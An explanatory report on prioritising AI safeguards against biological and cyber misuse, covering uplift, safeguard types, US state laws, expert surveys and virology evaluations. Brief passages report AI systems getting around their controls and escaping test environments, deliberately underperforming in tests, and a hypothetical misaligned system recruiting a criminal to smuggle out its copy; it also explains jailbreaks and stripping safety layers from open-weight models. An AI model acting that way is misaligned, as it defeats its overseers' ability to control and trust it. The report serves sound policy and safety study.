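# Biological and Cyber Misuse of AI: Why They Come First for Safeguards, How Policies Are Judged, and What Safeguards Cost Open Debate

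## What are biological and cyber misuse, and what do safeguards do?

A person misuses artificial intelligence (AI) when they deliberately use it to cause harm. Biological misuse means using AI to help make or release a biological weapon. Cyber misuse means using it to break into, disable or damage computer systems. Both concerns are mainly about general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain science, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision.

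Since 2023 many AI developers and officials have argued that safeguards should address biological and cyber misuse first. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or checking orders for synthetic DNA. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work and public debate, because much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps a doctor or a network administrator, and a danger is hard to debate when nobody may publish its details.

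### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that "harmful" is a political word, so they focus on cases that large parts of society would condemn. Bioweapon attacks and the sabotage of power grids easily meet that standard. Propaganda and offensive images are more contentious.

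*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts AI risks by who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse the user is the adversary, while in misalignment the AI system itself knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single party at fault. The paper separates these causes because each calls for a different remedy. Developers can keep a malicious user away from a dangerous capability, but they have to change how they train and oversee a misaligned system. A real case can involve both misuse and misalignment, for example if a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle a copy of it out of the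 company.

Solving misalignment would not solve misuse and might make it worse, because a system that reliably does what people ask will also do what a malicious person asks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, although they think other approaches could in principle avoid the trade-off.

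### Uplift

A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with it than with the other tools and information available to them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses search engines, openly available documents and ordinary software as the baseline, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook provides no uplift, even if the passage is alarming. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group access to a model and comparing how well that group and a group without access perform the same task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A related term, marginal risk, means the risk that a model or a decision adds to what would exist without it.

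"Uplift" refers to two different worries. One is that AI will help novices do what experts can already do, which would increase the number of people able to mount an attack. The other is that AI will help experts do what nobody could do before, which would make the worst possible attack more damaging.

Novices need more than facts, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can rarely write down. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats the lack of such skill as a significant remaining barrier for non-experts, though it also cites an analysis arguing that people overstate this barrier. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5 now outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Researchers cannot tell from an experiment on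 novices whether a model is dangerous in the hands of a trained virologist, or from a test of expert-level problem-solving whether a beginner could use the answers.

### Dual-use knowledge

Knowledge or technology is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Biology has many examples. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why a request alone often doesn't show whether the person making it means well. Computer security is also dual-use, because searching for a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the searcher plans to fix it or exploit it.

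Safeguards hinder some legitimate work because the knowledge they restrict is dual-use, meaning it can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They would restrict what AI can do, or who can use it, only when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrow. People who accept these conditions can still disagree about whether they hold for a given model.

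### The kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, catalogued the options for biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Most of them apply to cyber misuse as well. In order, from the training of a model to the physical world, the main kinds are these:

1. Removing data: developers filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, but they struggle to remove all of it without damaging useful knowledge, and a model may infer what is missing from harmless sources.
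2. Training to refuse: developers teach the model to decline dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge stays in place, and a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) can bring it out.
3. Classifiers: smaller AI systems inspect requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous, but they also block some harmless requests, known as false positives, and miss some harmful ones.
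4. Account monitoring: staff and software look for suspicious patterns across a user's activity over time, but they cannot always tell a persistent attacker from a persistent researcher, and the watching intrudes on privacy.
5. User vetting: a company checks who its customers are and gives approved ones capabilities that it blocks for the general public, an arrangement called trusted access, but impostors can use stolen identities and honest users may lack the right credentials.
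6. Restricted release: a developer offers a new model to a small group before widening access, which gives it time to find problems but has no effect on similar models from other developers.
7. Controls outside the model: DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences and software makers repair flaws quickly, which helps whichever AI an attacker used, but only where suppliers take part and owners install the repairs.

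Developers combine these measures because each one misses some misuse. They hope the measures fail independently, so that an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another. How well any combination works is uncertain, and the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend one. The only measures it found in every member company's safety policy were refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. It noted in July 2025 that some DNA suppliers did not screen their orders, because no law required them to.

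Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests and so undermines a safeguard far more. When a classifier blocks something, a company can refuse the request outright or use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

Several of the seven measures work only if the developer runs the model on its own computers, which is not a safe assumption for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can no longer monitor how people use it or take it back. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that users can copy such a model, train it further and remove its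 safety layers, so releasing it may expose the public to more harm than offering the same model through a company's service. Protection against misuse of open-weight models therefore depends more on the choice of training data and on controls in the physical world.

### How the two domains came to the front, 2023–2026

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) briefly covers present problems such as bias and the distant prospect of uncontrollable AI, but concentrates on what might happen within two to three years. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to cause harm with biology. They found that models at the time could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated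 that later models might fill in all of them, and asked that testing put misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials first because of the "mix of imminence and severity". The evidence was stronger for biology, although Amodei described the study only in outline, than for cyber, where there was only a suspicion that something similar might be possible.

The same year, the White House issued an executive order calling for tests of whether AI lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The declaration from an international summit at Bletchley Park in England listed misuse and cybersecurity among the risks of the most advanced models.

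Companies, meanwhile, began to write safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies publicly promised to do so. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The text left the choice of risks to the companies. Ministers from 27 nations were more specific and agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

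Thresholds soon affected products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without proof that the models would help. Cyber thresholds were less settled; Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had them while Anthropic's policy of February 2026 did not. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the American policy debate afterwards, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns.

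By then, state legislatures had begun to pass laws addressing AI catastrophes. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law closely tracks the definitions in the California and New York laws and adds mandatory independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

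The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a numerical definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

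- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Both statutes reflect the idea of marginal risk by excluding information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Expert-level help with a bioweapon counts even when a person directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. An AI-assisted attack that a hacker closely directs throughout therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however large the damage, even though California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking among their reasons for acting. Both laws require large developers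 to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but neither prescribes a particular safeguard.

### Three meanings of open discourse

Critics who say that safeguards threaten open discourse may mean any of three things, and a policy can restrict one without restricting the others. For example, a classifier that blocks a question about virology does not stop a journal from publishing the answer.

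The most familiar safeguard limits what people may ask an AI. When Anthropic first released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including those from students and patients as well as from anyone dangerous.

Safeguards can also limit what researchers and companies publish, including papers, software and model weights. True information that can cause harm, or help someone cause it, is called an information hazard. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI researchers could withhold certain discoveries for this reason, and that in extreme cases governments might consider secrecy orders on patents.

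Open discourse can also mean public debate about the risk itself. Amodei gave senators the biology findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a fuller briefing in private. The companies at Seoul promised transparency, with exceptions that included cases where it would increase risk. In California and New York, developers may redact parts of their published safety documents to protect public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as public safety allows and keep the full text for five years.

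## Why put biology and cyber ahead of other AI risks?

Developers cannot guard against every AI risk with equal care, and limits on what people may ask or publish are easier to justify for a few grave dangers than for every risk. The argument for starting with biological and cyber misuse has six premises, some of which hold better for biology and others for cyber.

1. The worst outcome is very large. Biology makes the stronger case, because a pathogen can go on infecting people long after the attacker has stopped. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Catastrophic AI misuse*, worries more about bioweapons than about any other new weapon. It thinks cyberattacks are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival unless they open the way to something else, such as a nuclear arsenal.
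2. AI relaxes a real constraint. In biology the constraint is expertise, and in cyber it is skilled labour, since a team of human hackers can examine only so much software. Cyber makes the stronger case, because an entire attack can take place on computers. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work.
3. One hostile user among many is enough. To take invented figures, if one user in ten million were willing to attempt mass murder, a service with 500 million users would have 50 of them. A single release of a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic. Cyber has many more attackers, but most of them want money, and a criminal gains little from wrecking the economy that pays the ransom.
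4. The harm is hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a spreading virus. After a cyberattack, owners can often restore their systems and repair the flaw, though they cannot recover stolen secrets or undo deaths.
5. Models are at or near the required ability now. The evidence is firmer for cyber. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. In biology, researchers still argue over how much models help a novice in practice.
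6. A developer can act on the danger directly. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests and close accounts in both domains. Restrictions can in principle be narrower in biology, because few people have a legitimate need to make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas every network defender needs to find flaws. The premise fails in both domains once a developer has released a model's weights.

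Biological misuse could therefore do larger and more permanent harm, while there is stronger evidence that models can already help with cyberattacks. People who argue for prioritizing both together can end up describing a risk with the death toll of a pandemic and the proven abilities of a hacking model, although neither risk has yet been shown to have both.

The premise about hostile users is the hardest to test. The Global Terrorism Database records only 36 attacks with a biological weapon in 50 years, out of 209,706 attacks, or about one in 5,800, according to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*. The centre points to how hard such weapons are to produce. If that explains the low number, AI could lead to more attacks, but if few terrorists want biological weapons, AI would change little. Some terrorists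 have at least wanted permission for mass killing. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, describes a fatwa of May 2003 in which a militant Saudi cleric approved the use of weapons of mass destruction on large numbers of American civilians.

### How developers reach the same list

Meta, which owns Facebook, has published the test behind its own list. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) considered only outcomes that met all four of these criteria:

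- plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one scenario along it;
- catastrophic: the effects would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible;
- net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using existing tools and resources;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects immediately, or could not avoid them because no feasible remedy exists.

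Meta concluded that the most urgent outcomes were in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. It has since replaced that framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps all four criteria, adds loss of control as a third area and changes the meaning of "net new". The 2025 version compared an outcome with what people could do using existing tools, which, read literally, included AI models already on the market. The new baseline excludes general-purpose AI, so Meta can no longer discount a danger on the ground that a competitor's model already poses it.

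OpenAI uses almost the same test. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds "measurable" to Meta's four terms, and a capability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Three areas qualify under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company placed other dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, in a research category because it did not yet understand or know how to test them well enough. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it, after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold.

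Other developers name similar dangers. A policy proposal by Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the three. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives the industry's common explanation, which is that a few risks deserve special treatment because the harm would be large, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible.

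This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that apply nearly identical criteria will produce nearly identical lists. The criteria also favour sudden events that a laboratory can simulate. A slow loss of democratic control would fail Meta's test however bad it became. Meta regards harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly remedy, as serious but handles them through other processes. A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to use such criteria, since it needs something it can test before release, but the risks they exclude are not necessarily smaller.

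Putting biology and cyber first may also leave developers poorly prepared for unexpected risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

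### What 272 experts put first

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, provides a check from outside the companies. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

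The experts did not put the 24 risks in order. For each risk within their own expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. The experts answered once on the assumption that governments and organisations carried on as usual, and again on the assumption that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The researchers then calculated the averages. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

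| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The study does not rank biological, chemical and cyber weapons separately. It groups them with nuclear weapons, explosives and autonomous weapons in one category, which tied for first place on severity. That category's estimated chance of catastrophe is 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and the estimates for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and power centralisation fall within that interval. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as weapons design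 and hacking whether the harm comes from misuse, a misaligned system or an accident, so an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in either that category or the weapons category.

It is also unclear whether biology or cyber pushed the weapons category up. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, gave Burnham an explanation almost entirely about cyber in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He said AI is improving fast at coding and hacking, and most modern infrastructure depends on software. A cyberattack could also count as a catastrophe in this study without killing anyone, if it cost more than $100 billion.

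In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Weapons and cyberattacks again came first, chosen by 26.8%, narrowly ahead of power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Still, nearly three-quarters of the panel left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

The percentages are less reliable than the broad grouping. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic measures in place. Estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates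 of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

The heads of AI companies seem to agree more. In July 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that its writers ask almost every AI leader in private which AI risk worries them most, and that almost all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. The column called this plausible but not likely. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with senior figures from Microsoft and Meta, had signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons.

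Axios cited the 272-expert study in support, but its column and the study measured different things. The 12% that Axios quoted for weapons covers the whole category, including cyberattacks. The column also did not report how many people were asked. Asking "What worries you most?" can lead people to name the worst thing they can imagine, while experts in the Delphi study had to spread their estimates over mild outcomes as well as terrible ones. The private answers are good evidence of what AI leaders fear and help explain why companies guard biology so heavily, but they add little to what is known about how likely those harms are.

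### Rival orderings

One argument for putting loss of control first is that an AI system that has escaped human control could cause a catastrophe nobody intended, and people might have no way to correct the system afterwards. A misuse catastrophe requires someone who wants it, and the authorities may be able to deter or arrest that person. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written with contributors from Chinese and foreign institutions, warns that nobody has a rigorous scientific guarantee that a superintelligent system would stay controllable. It also cites tests in 2026 in which models affected real systems outside the test environment. One OpenAI model got around its controls, while Anthropic's models got out because staff had set up the tests wrongly. Neglect of the risk also strengthens the case for putting it first. Stelling and colleagues found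 that companies' measures against loss of control were mostly open research directions.

Defenders of the usual order reply that developers can already test for biological and cyber misuse and block much of it, while it is hard to predict what loss of control would look like. Meta, for example, tests for failures of oversight because it cannot foresee many of the harms that might follow. Some safeguards, such as monitoring and protecting model weights from theft, also help against both misuse and loss of control. This is a sensible reason to deploy misuse safeguards first, but not to think loss of control is less dangerous. If the tools for dealing with loss of control are immature, it needs more research. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at roughly 17% under business as usual, not far below the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

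Others would start with harms that already have identifiable victims, such as fraud, invasions of privacy and discriminatory decisions. The World Internet Conference report puts crime, false information and failures in critical systems ahead of catastrophic risks as current concerns. It cites a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Part of that rise may reflect heavier news coverage. When Saeri and colleagues piloted their survey, they had to raise the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Losses like these, spread over many small crimes, fall outside the single-incident definitions in the California and New York laws.

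Those who put biology and cyber first reply that societies can learn from frequent harms but might not get a second chance after a pandemic. Banks learn to spot new kinds of fraud, and platforms take down fakes, as one did with a deepfake video that falsely announced a candidate's withdrawal from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. The World Internet Conference report itself recommends quick containment for frequent, localised harms, and testing before release for harms that could be widespread and irreversible. A company can do both, but it must divide its money and staff between them.

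This objection is stronger against prioritizing biology than against prioritizing cyber. The same report includes cyberattacks among the harms already occurring, and Meta now lists automated scams on a huge scale as a possible cyber catastrophe. A developer that put present harms first would keep working on cyber misuse and might well cut back its work on biological misuse.

Safeguards against misuse could worsen a different risk, concentration of power. If AI can replace workers, officials and soldiers, rulers and companies will depend less on everyone else's cooperation, and strikes, boycotts and votes may lose their force. A regime that entrenched itself this way might last for generations. Saeri and colleagues concede that their scale may understate such an outcome, which could rank with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million. Restricted access adds to the worry because a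 company that withholds its strongest model from the public still has it, as do the governments and firms it approves. 80,000 Hours already expects large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China to control the most capable AI.

How much safeguards add to this concentration of power depends on what they restrict. A narrow block on help with dangerous pathogens takes little power from ordinary people, who had no use for such help. Blocking advanced hacking skills shifts much more power, because approved organisations gain an advantage in both defence and attack over everyone outside the programme. Open release would not remove the imbalance, since the largest firms would still own most of the computing power. The objection is therefore strongest against restrictions on cyber capabilities and against any scheme in which a company chooses its trusted users without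 outside scrutiny.

Some security writers accept the focus on weapons but think developers are worried about the wrong attacker. An opinion article in TIME argues that AI companies and their advisers are fixated on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pay too little attention to states and organised groups. States have laboratories, trained scientists and money, and several have run programmes for weapons of mass destruction. They may also have their own AI models, in which case an American company's refusals would hardly slow them down. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, studies the lone attacker in detail but calls this one narrow pathway and says that state misuse needs separate analysis. It concludes that a lone attacker is very unlikely to start an epidemic because of three technical barriers, though future AI might erode them.

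US officials first underestimated the threat of terrorism and then, within a few years, overestimated it, according to Bergen's article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He recalls that before September 2001, senior officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite repeated warnings from the CIA. After the attacks, by his account, fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction took hold at the top of government, and he calls the record since then a history of hype.

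The better answer to the objection is that a developer's safeguards work best on people who depend on its model, who are mostly individuals and small groups. Governments have other ways to deal with hostile states, such as treaties, sanctions and the threat of retaliation, but these hardly affect an anonymous attacker. Developers also give some attention to skilled groups. Meta's scenarios cover both state and non-state attackers, from small cells with little training to well-resourced teams trying to create new biological agents. The more serious error would be for governments to copy a developer's list and treat it as a complete account of the threat.

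### How the ranking changes with the criterion

People who disagree about which AI risk comes first are often answering different questions. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, summarised by 80,000 Hours, for example, 1,345 AI researchers were asked about a set of future scenarios. Among them, 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The surveyors could not tell whether a respondent was concerned because a scenario would be disastrous, because it was likely, or both.

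Which AI risks are "most severe" depends on how severity is measured. Engineered pandemics and loss of control rank highest by the worst outcome anyone can credibly describe, with cyberattacks well behind. When severity is averaged over all the outcomes experts think possible, weapons and cyberattacks tie with dangerous capabilities and an AI race in the study by Saeri and colleagues, and false information is close behind.

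The most likely attacks are much more conventional. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that propaganda is the most common terrorist use of AI so far, and that extremists have also sought its help with ordinary explosives. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that AI will probably reinforce trends such as lone-actor violence and online propaganda without creating wholly new kinds of terrorism. Tests for pandemic risk are of little use in assessing these cases because, as the article in TIME points out, making explosives or chemical weapons involves different technical steps from making a contagious virus.

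AI is already used for fraud and false information. Among the risks that could become catastrophic, cyber misuse is closer than biological misuse, because OpenAI has a model at its highest cyber threshold and a cyber attacker needs no laboratory. The soonest risk is not necessarily the most urgent. The World Internet Conference report measures urgency by how often a harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. A fast-moving epidemic could therefore call for urgent preparation even if it were years away.

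Tractability, or how far effort would reduce a risk, is the criterion with the least evidence. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about it directly, but their two scenarios give a hint. Pragmatic measures cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half for an AI race, by a little over two-fifths for weapons and cyberattacks, and by just under two-fifths for power centralisation. The researchers caution that the larger reductions may partly reflect higher starting points, and different experts may have imagined different measures. With pragmatic measures in place, the estimate for environmental harm was 12%, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, although environmental harm had not been among the five most severe risks.

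The answer also depends on whether a developer or a government is setting priorities. Saeri and colleagues trace the concentration of power largely to market structure, which a company's safety team cannot change, though competition policy can. A safety team can train a model to refuse help with a pathogen, or watch for accounts that are probing hospital networks, so there is a strong case for putting biology and cyber first among a developer's own safeguards. A government has less reason to adopt the same order because it can also regulate markets, prosecute fraud and negotiate with other states.

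## How much does AI help someone trying to make a biological weapon?

Researchers cannot ask people to build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps, so they rely on indirect evidence. They test models on relevant knowledge, ask people to plan attacks on paper, watch novices do harmless laboratory work, and study how customers use commercial models. Studies of laboratory work and real use provide more direct evidence than knowledge tests, but they take longer and usually cover older or weaker models.

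The evidence is mixed. The newest models outscore every virologist who has taken the best-known test of practical virology. But in the largest laboratory trial, held in mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core work than novices with only the internet.

### Knowledge tests

Two non-profits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Its 322 questions cover basic knowledge, interpreting images, and tacit knowledge. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore suggests that a model could help a working virologist whose experiment has failed, but none of the questions involve designing a weapon.

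In SecureBio's human baseline, described in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each virologist named the methods they knew best and received questions on those methods. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says they had not written or reviewed these questions, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* adds that they could use the internet. Even so, they averaged only 22.1%. The questions are difficult, and the multiple-response format requires selecting every correct answer, so the score does not show how often virologists are wrong about their own work.

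Models passed that average some time ago and have kept improving. The newest score here, from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, is for a model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026.

| Who took the test | Score | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, each in their own field | 22.1% | n/a |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
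| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | all |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | all |

The model scores cover the whole test, while the last column compares each model with the experts on the questions those experts answered. Even GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly half the questions, so a person relying on it would still need to notice when it was wrong.

Scores from different companies are harder to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers reported results on different variants of the VCT and often left out details readers need. It checked companies' reports against a list of reporting criteria. For any single test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23.

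Many older tests are no longer useful because models now score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found this for most public multiple-choice tests in the field, though the VCT was an exception at the time. SecureBio has since added harder tests, such as World-Class Bio, which has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it.

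Question-and-answer tests also don't measure what a model can do with other software. In another SecureBio test, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI and specialised biological tools may have abilities in combination that evaluators miss when they test each one separately.

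Most importantly, testing a model alone leaves out the person using it. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a bad answer. In one study, novices given several leading models were about four times as accurate across eight biology tests as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on some tests. They were still less accurate than the models working alone, so they weren't making full use of the models' abilities. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how performance on such tests translates into real-world risk.

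### Planning studies

In a planning study, people write plans for an attack or a related scientific task, and experts grade them. This tests how well a person and a model perform together, but not whether the plans would work.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research institute RAND, describes the best-known early study. In it, 36 people, from novices to specialists, played the part of attackers. Some had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. The study found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. Users of one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only group, and users of the other scored slightly above it. The chatbots were public versions from 2023 that sometimes refused to help, so the result reflected their safeguards as well as their ability.

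OpenAI avoided that complication the same year by testing a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It recruited 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

Trials with newer models have found larger effects among trained people, so RAND's finding no longer describes what current models can do for a trained biologist. Anthropic reported that participants with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as others did with the internet alone. In Anthropic's trial of its Mythos Preview model, published in 2026, biologists with AI scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those without, a significant difference. The graders still judged none of the plans fully viable. The studies used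 different tasks, participants and scoring, so their results don't form a single trend.

Specialists who talked to models directly reached similar conclusions. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning versions of GPT-5.5. In one exchange, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study that was still unpublished. SecureBio thought the model's refusals probably limited its value to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its high-level advice. SecureBio later found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts "meaningful" help on dual-use tasks, although people still had to make up for the model's limited judgement. Because these are the impressions of a few specialists, with no comparison group, they are much more useful for identifying what kind of help a model gives than for measuring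 how much.

Anthropic drew on several kinds of evidence when it assessed Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying the publicly available Fable 5. Anthropic asks two separate questions about biological and chemical weapons:

- Known weapons: could the model significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use one? Anthropic found this hard to answer with full confidence. The model gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time, so the company treats it as having the capability.
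- New weapons: could the model replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need? Anthropic concluded that it could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

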